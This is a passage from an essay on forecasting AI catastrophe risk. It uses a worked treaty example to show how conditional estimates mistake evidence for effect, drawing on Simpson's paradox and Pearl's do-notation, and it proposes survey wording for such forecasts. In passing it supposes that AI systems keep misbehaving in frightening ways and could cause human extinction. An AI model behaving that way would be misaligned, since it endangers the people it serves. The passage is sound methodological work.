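Towns with high flood walls probably flood more often than towns without them, because towns build walls where floods are likely. The walls still keep water out. Someone who compared the two groups and concluded that walls cause floods would be mistaking a sign of flood risk for its cause.

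The same confusion is possible with any estimate of the form "the risk of catastrophe given a treaty". Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. A treaty would halve the risk either way:

| | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Chance that governments agree on one |
|---|---|---|---|
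| Alignment is hard | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Governments are much more likely to agree on a treaty if alignment is hard, because AI systems will then keep misbehaving in ways that frighten people.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 futures, 1,000 are hard and 1,000 are easy. Governments sign a treaty in 600 of the hard futures, and 180 of those end in catastrophe. They also sign a treaty in 100 of the easy ones, and 5 of those end in catastrophe. In total, 185 of the 700 futures with a treaty end in catastrophe, or 26.4%. Of the 1,300 futures without a treaty, 400 are hard and produce 240 catastrophes, while 900 are easy and produce 90. The total is 330 catastrophes in 1,300 futures, or 25.4%.

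Adopting the treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 35% (the average of 60% and 10%) to 17.5% (the average of 30% and 5%). But the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is 26.4% given a treaty and 25.4% given none, so a senator who read only those two figures would think the treaty slightly raises the risk. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The difference lies entirely in the weights. Write T for the treaty, H for hard alignment and E for easy alignment. The ordinary conditional probability is

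P(C | T) = P(H | T) × P(C | T and H) + P(E | T) × P(C | T and E)

and it weights the hard case by how common it is *among futures with a treaty*, which is 600 in 700, or 86%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for the effect of doing something:

P(C | do(T)) = P(H) × P(C | T and H) + P(E) × P(C | T and E)

Here the hard case keeps its original weight of 50%, because signing a treaty doesn't make alignment any harder. (This version of the formula assumes that nothing else affects both the chance of a treaty and the risk.)

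A senator with a deciding vote should compare 35% with 17.5%, since her own vote won't teach her anything about how hard alignment is. A pension fund that knows nothing about AI except that the treaty was signed should use 26.4%. Before the news, its estimate would have been 25.75%, the average over all 2,000 futures. The estimate should rise very slightly even though the treaty halved the risk, because learning that governments were frightened enough to sign raises it by more than the treaty's benefit lowers it. Ord distinguishes between changing a risk and learning about it, and here the two move the estimate in opposite directions.

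The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose a treaty has no effect and the risk depends only on whether governments are competent. There is a 50% chance that they are, and the risk is 20% if they are and 50% if they aren't. Competent governments have a 60% chance of signing the treaty, and incompetent ones have a 10% chance. The risk is then 24.3% given the treaty and 40.8% given no treaty, so the treaty appears to cut the risk by about two-fifths.

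Greenblatt's figures could be off in either direction for this reason. A world with ten years of international cooperation may have unusually capable governments, or AI may already have done something terrible there. If his 7% includes guesses like these, the gap between 7% and 75% doesn't measure how much moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk.

A's figures have the same weakness. A donor can use her 40% and 10% to judge what a strong response would achieve only if she means that the response itself would lower the risk from 40% to 10%. If she gave 10% partly because she also imagines wiser governments when she imagines a strong response, the donor's money will reduce the risk by less than the figures suggest.

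### Asking about adoption

"What is the probability of extinction if there is an international treaty?" permits either reading, and the respondent may not notice which one they have chosen. A question about adoption has to tell them not to treat the treaty as news:

> Suppose that on 1 January 2028 the US, China and every other country able to train advanced AI begin to enforce a ban on building superintelligence. Suppose they do so for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is or how capable their governments are, and that everything before that date has gone as you would expect. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?

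The survey would then ask the same question about a world where no such ban comes into force, again for unrelated reasons. It should also specify what governments do instead. Otherwise, one respondent will assume they do nothing, and another will assume they pass strict national laws.

To check whether respondents have followed the instruction, researchers can ask them how likely alignment is to be hard, then ask again supposing the treaty exists. A respondent in the example above should say 50% both times. If the answer rises to 86%, the respondent is treating the treaty as evidence that alignment is hard.

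The instruction is somewhat artificial, because governments don't ban things for no reason, and a government that wasn't frightened might not enforce a ban for long. The question therefore has to specify that the ban is enforced. This makes the estimate easier to interpret but less useful to a campaigner, who can get a treaty signed but can't guarantee that anyone will obey it.

Another approach is to ask the forecaster for the underlying probabilities, as the commenter who worked with "latent facts" did. The forecaster gives the four risks in the table above and the chance that alignment is hard. Readers can then calculate the 35% and the 17.5% themselves and see why the treaty helps. But this approach requires five numbers, and it works only if the forecaster has thought of everything that affects both the treaty and the risk, which in this example would include the competence of governments.

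### A specimen statement

Few people will recite five numbers at a party. One commenter on the post pointed out that p(doom) spread because it fits into a tweet or a shouted conversation, and another, who wanted Yudkowsky's question to be punchier, suggested "What's your min(pol)?" A written estimate has more room. Forecaster A, who works for a campaign for AI safety laws, could publish this:

> I think there is a 15–20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If safety work and regulation stay at their December 2026 level, I'd put it at about 40%. If governments made a large and competent effort, it would be about 10%, counting only the effect of the effort itself, whatever led them to make it. I think there's a 75% chance that they will make such an effort. These estimates assume that my campaign and others like it continue; if the whole movement stopped tomorrow, the overall risk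 would be about 30%. I haven't adjusted these figures toward other people's opinions.

If an editor has room for only one sentence, it should be "about 40% if we do no more than we do now, and about 10% if governments make a serious effort".
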